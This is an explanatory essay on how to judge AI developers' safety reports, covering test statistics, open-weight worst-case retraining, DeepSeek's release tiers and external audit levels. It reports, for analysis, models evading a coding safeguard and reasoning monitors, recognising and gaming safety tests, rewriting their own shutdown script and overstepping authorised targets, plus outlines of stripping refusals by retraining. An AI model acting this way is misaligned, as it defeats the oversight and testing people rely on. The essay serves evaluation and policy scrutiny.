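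The format of a test can also hide a difference between models, so readers have reason to be suspicious when two models of different strength get the same score. OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, and had the models pick a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it.

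For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall or planning, which are very different abilities in a model helping an attacker. With only 33 questions, each is worth about three percentage points, and a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

All three reports fell short on the same seven criteria. They had no sample questions for any of these tests and no full description of elicitation, and the companies did not specify what results would have overturned their conclusions. This last omission seems the most serious, because a company that hasn't committed itself beforehand can find a reason to release the model whatever the score. Anthropic came closest. It published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the thresholds combine into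 a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only that it publish in advance an example of evidence that would worry it, which it could later revise.

OpenAI's recent cards partly do this. In the contents of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI separates the tests it used to decide whether the model had reached "High" or "Critical" biological capability from "additional informational assessments", so a reader can see which scores counted towards that decision. The card also has a section on the threats OpenAI had in mind.

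### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

STREAM covers a few tests in detail, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers nearly everything a company might disclose, from the sources of its training data to the number of its users. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The researchers invited 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. They compiled reports on six others, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

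The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

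The average was 58 in 2024, but companies changed less than the drop suggests. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of them stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies, without which the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that, of the nine companies scored in both years, seven fell and two rose. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. AI21 Labs still came near the top, but it no longer disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, which it had disclosed a year earlier.

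IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models refuse dangerous requests, because most of the points are for other things. The Index's findings on safety tests are more useful here. Companies usually published results on risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

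### How much a zero proves

The most reassuring number in a safety report is usually a zero, but it means little without the number of attempts. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company, reports that its testers tried 20 jailbreaks against Alder-1 and none worked. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* for which this chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

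| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence. Alder's result is therefore compatible with a jailbreak that works about one time in seven. Even a 1% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying, because a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

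The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will do. If Alder sent 20 different prompts 15 times each, it could truthfully report 300 trials, but its evidence about whether a new prompt would work is closer to 20 trials than to 300. If the staff's attempts were clumsy, even a large number of failures wouldn't rule out that a more skilled attacker could succeed.

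*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 post announcing the model, reports results from a test OpenAI built to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

These percentages could come from tests of very different sizes. A result that rounds to 48% requires at least 21 runs. Even if OpenAI ran each model only 21 times, the improvement over Sol is convincing, since a gap between ten out of 21 and zero out of 21 would almost never arise by chance. But the number of runs affects how much Astra might still overstep. Its true rate could be as high as 13% if OpenAI ran it 21 times, but no higher than about 1% if OpenAI ran it 300 times. OpenAI's sentence also leaves it unclear whether Astra, like Sol, ran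 without the product safeguards.

Articles about AI benchmarks often leave out uncertainty, as developers do. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 such articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A full card and an addendum

Two OpenAI documents from autumn 2026 show how the checklist works. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a full card. It is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 such documents. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and came out on 26 October, less than two months after the full card.

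The Astra documents handle the threshold well. Before the release, OpenAI published the definition of "Critical" cybersecurity capability from its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In its safety overview, OpenAI then described Astra's abilities in terms very close to the first condition. It also listed what it had done in response, including stricter isolation of the model during development, encryption of its saved copies and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

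A critic can follow this reasoning from threshold to result to precaution and see where to challenge it. For instance, "many" systems could mean ten or a thousand.

The comparisons in the card are harder to judge. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The test was large and used realistic material, so the improvement is probably real. But halving the rate is only reassuring if the previous rate was tolerable, and a comparison with OpenAI's own older model can't show that it was.

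Futurum Group reports in the same sentence that Astra never tried to get around Auto-Review, a Codex safeguard, while Sol did 5% of the time. If Astra's zero came from all 54,000 tasks, its true rate would almost certainly be below one in 18,000. But the card covers Auto-Review in a separate section, eleven pages before the section on the simulation, so the zero may well come from a much smaller test. Anyone relying on this result should look up the number of trials in the card.

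OpenAI also included outside findings and some bad news. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, both tested Astra's alignment. According to Forkast, the institute reported that Astra carried out attacks on software suppliers in simulated environments, writing malicious code and creating fake identities. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less "monitorable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its misbehaviour is harder to detect by watching the model, for instance by reading its reasoning. Disclosing this weakness in its new flagship makes OpenAI's favourable results somewhat more credible.

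Page counts would have been a poor guide to the adequacy of Astra's safety report. The chapter on monitorability fills 28 pages (43 to 70), and the chapter on dangerous capabilities comes after it. Jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model through a document or web page) get four pages, and Apollo Research's findings get less than one. A business that wants to put Astra in a customer-service tool would learn more from the four pages on attacks than from the monitorability chapter, while a researcher who studies loss of control would probably find the monitorability chapter more useful.

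The Terra addendum follows much of the same outline, with sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, false statements and alignment. This is more than OpenAI published for o3-pro. However, the addendum has only one section on jailbreaks, while the Astra card has separate sections for fixed prompts and for conversations over several turns. A reader should check which kind of attack Terra's figure covers, because a model that withstands one hostile message may still fail after ten.

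Addenda are also hard to score. Under STREAM's rule, an addendum gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the main card. That seems too strict for two closely related models, provided the developer makes clear which results are new and which it carried over. Otherwise, readers may think OpenAI ran tests on Terra that it ran only on Astra.

### Weak elicitation and familiar questions

A developer can complete the whole checklist in good faith and still publish a misleading report. One common cause is weak elicitation, meaning tests that don't bring out everything the model can do. This is why OpenAI called its o1 results a lower bound. The accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro on biology questions showed how much a stronger setting can raise a score.

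Developers also have a motive to try less hard on tests of dangerous ability, because high scores might delay the model's release, whereas high scores on tests of general ability help sell it. A reader can check for this by comparing how the company ran the two kinds of test. If it gave the model tools and long reasoning time for the benchmarks in the launch post, but only plain prompts for the biology tests, the biology scores are probably too low.

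Test results can also mislead if the model saw the questions in training. A model that has memorised answers to a virology test will look more dangerous than it is, while one that has learned to refuse the particular requests in a public set of harmful prompts will look safer than it is, because it may still comply with new requests worded differently. The second error is more worrying, and readers usually can't rule it out because none of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed the overlap between their training data and the tests. Private or newly written tests are better evidence, which is a reason to accept a developer keeping most of its questions secret.

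Tests also become less able to distinguish between models as they age. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together for small differences to mean much. If a test of dangerous knowledge is saturated, a developer can truthfully report that its new model scored about the same as the last one, even if the new model has more dangerous knowledge.

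### Evaluation awareness

The fastest-growing problem in 2026 is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. This mainly affects tests of behaviour, such as those that check whether a model deceives its user or resists being shut down. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability, although it would need a reason to do so.

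*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, had tested models from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. The laboratory's founders used a well-known Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or continued operation. Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the American level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, compared with nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional.

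A 60% awareness score doesn't establish how often models adjust their behaviour once they detect a test, though Constantin's article presents them as doing so. A model can notice that a story is implausible and still act as it would have otherwise. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and a researcher who reads its reasoning will then miss that recognition. The test is also famous and rather theatrical, so a model that recognises it might not recognise a test built around an ordinary office task.

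OpenAI's models have the same problem. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that this awareness limits what its alignment results show. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI noted in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises more of its tests.

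Finding no failures is weaker evidence when the model suspected it was being tested, and we can roughly estimate how much weaker. Suppose Alder runs 100 tests of whether Alder-1 deceives its users and finds no deception, but in 60 of them the model wrote that it was probably in a test. If Alder disregards those 60, it has zero failures in 40 trials, and the highest plausible rate of deception rises from 3% to about 7%. The evidence is noticeably weaker but far from worthless. This correction may still be too small, because Alder-1 could have recognised some of the remaining 40 tests without saying so in writing. Those 40 may also be the milder scenarios, which looked ordinary because little was at stake.

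A reader should look for how often the model showed awareness of being tested, whether it behaved differently when it did, and whether any of the tests resembled real work, because a developer's promise that the model was unaware is not enough. OpenAI's simulation with 54,000 Codex tasks is a good example of a realistic test, since the tasks came from actual use. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools. This monitoring can catch problems the tests missed, but only once the model is in use, and Astra's reduced monitorability makes them harder to catch.

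### What a developer may reasonably withhold

Many developers would object that a full report would help attackers, and the objection has some force. A detailed description of how testers got the best biological advice out of a model is close to instructions for doing it again, and a sample question about a particular pathogen may reveal which step matters most. STREAM addresses this risk by removing or changing criteria that the biosecurity experts consulted thought too sensitive.

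But most of the checklist is harmless. An attacker gains almost nothing from the name of the tested version, the number of trials, the date on which the company set its threshold or the score of a human expert. For the sensitive remainder, a developer has several options short of silence:

- It can redact. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a question about modifying a pathogen with the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps blacked out. A reader can still see that the question demands a detailed protocol, and how difficult it is compared with the rest of the test.
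- It can report whether the model crossed a threshold without giving the exact score. Bowen and colleagues regard this as the minimum.
- It can show the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then writes a public statement about what it saw.

STREAM gives full credit for withheld details if an outside body confirms them. This is a sensible compromise, but the confirmation has to be specific. "An outside expert reviewed our methods" could mean a month's work or a phone call. A useful statement would name the reviewer, describe the material they saw and give their opinion on a definite question, such as whether the elicitation was good enough to support the conclusion.

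A developer that withholds information should say whether it is doing so for public safety or commercial secrecy. Companies in other industries have used gaps in the evidence to their own advantage. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, exposing many patients to heart risks. Readers cannot tell whether an AI company has omitted a figure for similar reasons. When a company leaves out something as harmless as the number of trials without explanation, the fair response is to ask for it and give the result little weight until the company answers.

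## What an open-weight release needs to document in addition

An open-weight model needs everything on that checklist and more, because a developer that publishes weights gives up most of its means of correcting a mistake. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can release a hosted model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, and Z.ai publishes open-weight models itself, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. If someone finds a serious flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working and their owners may never update them.

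A downloaded copy also runs without the filters on the developer's servers, and their absence can make a large difference. In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 12% figure alone would mislead a business that runs the weights on its own machines.

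Users can also retrain the model, which can remove the refusals it was trained to give. Tse and colleagues note that one person's altered copy can then spread to many people who couldn't have made it themselves. Companies often train a downloaded model a little further on their own harmless data, and this can also weaken its refusals without anyone noticing. A business that plans to customise a model should therefore repeat the safety tests on its own version.

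For these reasons, a report on the hosted version does not cover the download, even if the weights are identical. The developer needs to add three things:

- **Results without server-side safeguards.** These describe what a user gets on the day of the download.
- **Worst-case results after hostile retraining.** These estimate what a capable attacker could turn the model into. The developer can publish the scores without explaining how to reproduce them.
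- **A comparison with models already available.** This helps a reader judge how much the release adds to what attackers can already do.

Testing a model with the filters off doesn't replace testing it after retraining, because the model can still refuse requests, which can lower its score.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The first full example of this evidence came in August 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe the released version, which an attacker can change. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained the larger model themselves, as an attacker might.

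OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. It first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities did not suffer. OpenAI then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two areas, training it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises with a computer terminal. The company described the training only in outline and did not release the retrained versions.

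OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first was whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The useful comparison for the first question was o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High". For the second, OpenAI used the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as comparisons.

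| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
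| Average of four SecureBio tests | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Lower | Not compared |

The long-answer test on biological threats is the best argument for testing a retrained version as well. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A safety report based only on the released version would have shown a perfect result for a model that knew a great deal about biological threats. The retrained version still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

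Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

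OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area, and the company released the weights. METR reviewed the study's methods.

Wallace and colleagues list weaknesses in their study. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also retrained only gpt-oss. Attackers could have improved the rival open models as well, so the comparison with those models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But any failure to bring out the full ability of gpt-oss makes it look further below "High" than it was, and nothing in the assessment against "High" offsets that error.

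The method remains more useful than the results. In 2025 it was reassuring that no model could get through a simulated network unaided, but by December 2026 MiniMax reported that its M4 model could attack the company's own infrastructure. A developer releasing weights now would need to rerun the whole exercise against current models, because the old result for gpt-oss is almost no evidence about its successors.

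### Weaker capability as a substitute for retraining

About a month later, Meta took a simpler approach with Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming. In its preparedness report, Meta argued that the model would add no serious new risk because it was weaker than others already available. The report did not cover the possibility that someone could retrain the model to cause harm.

This can be reasonable, because a worst-case study is expensive and a model that trails the best open models by a wide margin before retraining will probably trail them afterwards. But retraining doesn't help every model equally. It raised some of gpt-oss's biology scores dramatically and barely changed its hacking scores, largely because the model had been refusing in biology but not in hacking. A low score may therefore reflect refusals, poor elicitation or a real lack of ability, and only a lack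 of ability supports Meta's argument. A developer that relies on weaker capability should at least report how often the model refused during the tests and how far it trailed the best open models. A sensible minimum for retraining would be to train the model to stop refusing, without the expensive work of teaching it new skills.

If MiniMax publishes the weights of the public version of M4, readers will want to know whether retraining can bring back the abilities the company restricted in that version.

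FAR.AI has built a way to measure part of this. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models for biological, chemical and cyber abilities before and after removing the safeguards in several ways. The models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size.

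Two open-weight models from Alder, the imaginary company, illustrate why a larger model might have a larger gap. Assume that each model refuses questions it could answer as often as questions it couldn't, and that removing the safeguards doesn't change its knowledge.

| | Small Alder model | Large Alder model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions it answers correctly when it tries | 40% | 80% |
| Dangerous questions it refuses | 80% | 95% |
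| Correct answers a user gets from the released version | 8% | 4% |
| Correct answers after someone removes the refusals | 40% | 80% |
| Safety gap | 32 points | 76 points |

The large model looks twice as safe as the small one when released, but it is twice as dangerous once its safeguards are removed. An ordinary report on refusals would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for anyone worried about attackers.

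The toolkit is public, so a customer or researcher can use it to test a model whose developer hasn't done so. But it mostly measures the capabilities that removing safeguards uncovers. OpenAI also tried to teach its model new skills, and someone with a large budget might do the same, so the measured gap may understate what an attacker could gain.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, whose models are among the best-known open-weight releases, published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding whether to publish weights. It had not previously told the public how it made this decision. 程 (2026) describes the summary in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

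DeepSeek's list includes loss of control, which the framework by Tse and colleagues leaves out because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The result with the shutdown script suggests that they should reconsider, because DeepSeek's guardrails evidently suppressed some of that behaviour and a downloaded copy doesn't have them.

For each risk area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Hosting a model, as on DeepSeek's own website, and publishing its weights for download are separate channels, and each needs its own approval. Before publishing weights, the company must also test the model with its server-side safeguards off.

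The evaluators then place the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading hosted ones.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consideration of a phased release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
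| L3 | Level with or above the leading hosted models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a safety margin that DeepSeek has documented internally |

A red line is an outcome the company considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after safeguards. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek assigns tiers separately for each risk area. This is sensible, because a model with a mediocre overall ranking could still be the best available at writing attack code.

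DeepSeek promises not to go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek makes this decision internally. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts when necessary, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

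The policy commits DeepSeek to publishing a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. These documents must give basic facts about the model, its training data and its known limitations, and include a statement that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy. The statement must name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators), and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision.

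Chinese developers have published so few safety results that this is a big promise. Its value will depend on what DeepSeek puts in the summary. Outsiders could check the reasoning from a table of scores with and without safeguards, but not from a sentence saying that the model passed.

L3 has a more serious gap. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses of the safety margin. The public may therefore learn that a margin exists without learning how large it is or how DeepSeek measured it. L3 covers the models for which a mistake would matter most, and no one can withdraw the weights if the committee was wrong. Confirmation from an outside body would give readers better evidence than the company's word.

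In the published accounts, testing without server-side safeguards means switching off the filters but leaving the model's trained refusals in place. None of these accounts mentions a test after hostile retraining. Without one, DeepSeek could place a model in L1 because it refused, while someone who retrained it to remove the refusals would have something closer to L2. The company's first model card under the policy should make clear whether its evaluators also tested the model after hostile retraining.

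### Does one more open model add much risk?

OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek all make some use of the marginal-risk argument. The argument is that attackers can already get models about as capable as the new one, so the new one gives them little extra, and releasing it does little additional harm. This can be a good argument, but each step needs evidence.

A claim that attackers already have comparable models should be tested against other open-weight models, because a hosted model's provider still controls access to it. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and that ordinary users could not get. They used it as an upper estimate of what attackers might extract from o3 with jailbreaks. That comparison helps to place gpt-oss in relation to "High", but it doesn't show that the same help was freely available. Compared with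 other open-weight models, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often by little. OpenAI therefore acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

The claim that the new model gives attackers little extra help usually rests on tests where it scores about the same as existing models. Many of these tests are too imprecise to detect a modest improvement, and some of the margins of error in the gpt-oss study were several percentage points wide. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal harm, since models can differ in how easy they are to run and retrain and in how often they make things up, as Wallace and colleagues mention. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the danger mainly to well-resourced attackers. A much smaller model with the same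 scores would put the same abilities within reach of many more people, but comparing scores would not reveal that difference.

Even if the argument holds for each release, its conclusion can fail for a series of them. Suppose human experts score 80% on a test of dangerous knowledge and the best open model scores 50%. Each new release scores four points higher than the last, which is within the test's five-point margin of error, so every developer can truthfully report no significant increase over the best existing model. After eight releases the score is 82%, and open models have overtaken the experts although no single release looked like a dangerous step. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned of this and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

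The argument also lets the least careful developer set the standard. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. That model then becomes the baseline, and more cautious companies can cite it to justify releases they would previously have refused.

DeepSeek's policy deals with part of this problem. An L1 model is by definition weaker than the best open model, so it can't raise the level of the best open models, and anything stronger needs a red-line analysis. DeepSeek also says it will record a release's cumulative contribution to each risk as well as its marginal one. But if a competitor publishes weights that are well past one of DeepSeek's red lines in cybersecurity, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could be past the line too and still count as L1, for which the tiers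 require no red-line analysis. The ordinary safety assessment might still catch it. The L3 boundary also moves as the leading hosted models improve, so a model that would have needed a documented safety margin this year may fall into L2 next year with exactly the same abilities.

The marginal-risk argument is still close to decisive for models clearly weaker than one already widely downloaded. Withholding them protects almost nobody, and requiring a million-dollar retraining study for every small model would mostly burden universities and start-ups. Near the frontier, the argument needs to be combined with a fixed limit, a level of danger beyond which a developer won't publish weights whatever its competitors have done. OpenAI's question about "High" served as that limit for gpt-oss.

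### The case for publishing weights

A fair assessment also has to count the public benefits of open weights, and Tse and colleagues describe substantial ones. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run an open model on their own machines. Researchers can study its internal workings, which some safety research requires and an ordinary hosted account doesn't allow. Developers can adapt it for languages and professions that large companies neglect, and security teams can use it to look for flaws without depending on a few providers. Open weights also make it harder for a handful of firms and countries to control the technology.

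These benefits are real, but the marginal-risk argument applies to some of them too. If attackers gain little from a new model because similar ones already exist, security teams and researchers may also gain little from its abilities. A frontier model offers more to all of these groups. Other benefits, such as competition and a wider choice of languages, depend less on whether the model is the most capable available. A developer that cites the benefits of openness should therefore explain which ones this release provides and whether a smaller model, or access for selected researchers, would provide most of them.

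Releasing the weights also makes up for some weaknesses in a safety report. Outsiders with the weights can check the developer's claims, strip the safeguards themselves and repeat one another's tests on an identical copy, which is much harder with a hosted model that changes every few weeks. Government testers have examined open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But if outsiders get the weights only on release day, attackers get them at the same time, and the test results come too late to prevent the release. A developer that wants credit for this scrutiny can give outside testers the weights a few weeks earlier, while their findings can still change its decision.

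## How outside evaluators and auditors check a developer that cooperates

A developer that cooperates can give outside evaluators access to things ordinary users can't see, such as a version of the model without refusals, the records of its own tests and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. But the developer usually influences how much time the evaluators get, and it may have a say in what they publish. The claim "A third party has tested our model" can therefore describe very different kinds of testing, and readers need to know the terms before deciding how much weight to give the result.

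### The terms of an outside check

Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company after examining only one part of it. An evaluator may establish that a model's filters work well without learning whether the company's own staff use the model unfiltered, or whether a thief could copy its weights. Even a model that the company never releases can cause harm. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the organisation as well as its models, and to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

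The time evaluators get matters almost as much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with a few days can run its existing tests, but it has little time to write new ones for the model or repeat a run after finding a broken tool. Broken tools usually lower a model's score, so rushed evaluations probably understate dangerous abilities more often than they overstate them.

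A developer may also want control over publication. Brundage and colleagues think a company should get a chance to correct factual errors, which is different from a right to soften or block the findings. A tester that depends on companies' goodwill may have to concede more than corrections. CAICT, the Chinese institute that anonymises most of its results, works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI, and those companies may only agree if their results are anonymised.

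Developers are generally free to release a model despite a bad finding from an outside evaluator. OpenAI did act when SecureBio found an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra too compliant. If developers promised to answer each recommendation publicly before release, they would still make the final decision, but inconvenient findings would be harder to ignore.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit institute, to promote audits of frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by AVERI's staff and their co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how much an auditor saw and how much they had to take on trust.

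| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | State of practice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Checks a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Mainly how that system behaves, provided the company's information was accurate | The best existing assessments |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company | Whether the company manages its risks well, with less taken on trust | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
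| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies claims continuously, with methods that can withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Alder, an imaginary company, says that its filters run on all traffic. To check this at AAL-1, an auditor might send test requests to Alder-1 and read server logs that Alder chose. At AAL-2, the auditor would choose which logs to pull, interview the engineers and ask who has permission to switch the filters off. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to notice if Alder had forged the logs, and nobody yet has a dependable way of doing that inside a company that controls its own computers.

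Auditors get more access at higher audit levels. Brundage and colleagues list access to the model's internals, its training process, governance records, staff interviews and the company's allocation of computing power. Auditors could use the computing records to find a large training run that the company never mentioned.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and, soon, AAL-2 for the companies closest to the frontier. The best assessments in January 2026 reached only AAL-1, the level that Brundage and colleagues want as a minimum. Some co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from growing demand for audits. This is a reason to examine their recommendations closely, but it has little bearing on whether the four levels describe real differences.

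An audit's level indicates only how far to believe its findings, so a high level is not necessarily a good result. An AAL-2 audit can find that a company is careless. The level also doesn't show how old the findings are. An audit of a hosted model may become misleading within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to be stated with its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. They would combine periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with automated monitoring of the model and fresh checks after a new release or a serious incident.

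There are few auditors to do all this. The paper also warns that auditing could become box-ticking, that the upper levels need technology nobody has built, and that companies may not volunteer to be audited. An audit costs money and may reveal problems, so where no law requires one, a developer needs another reason to pay for it, such as a customer or insurer that insists on it.

### Why the public interface is too little

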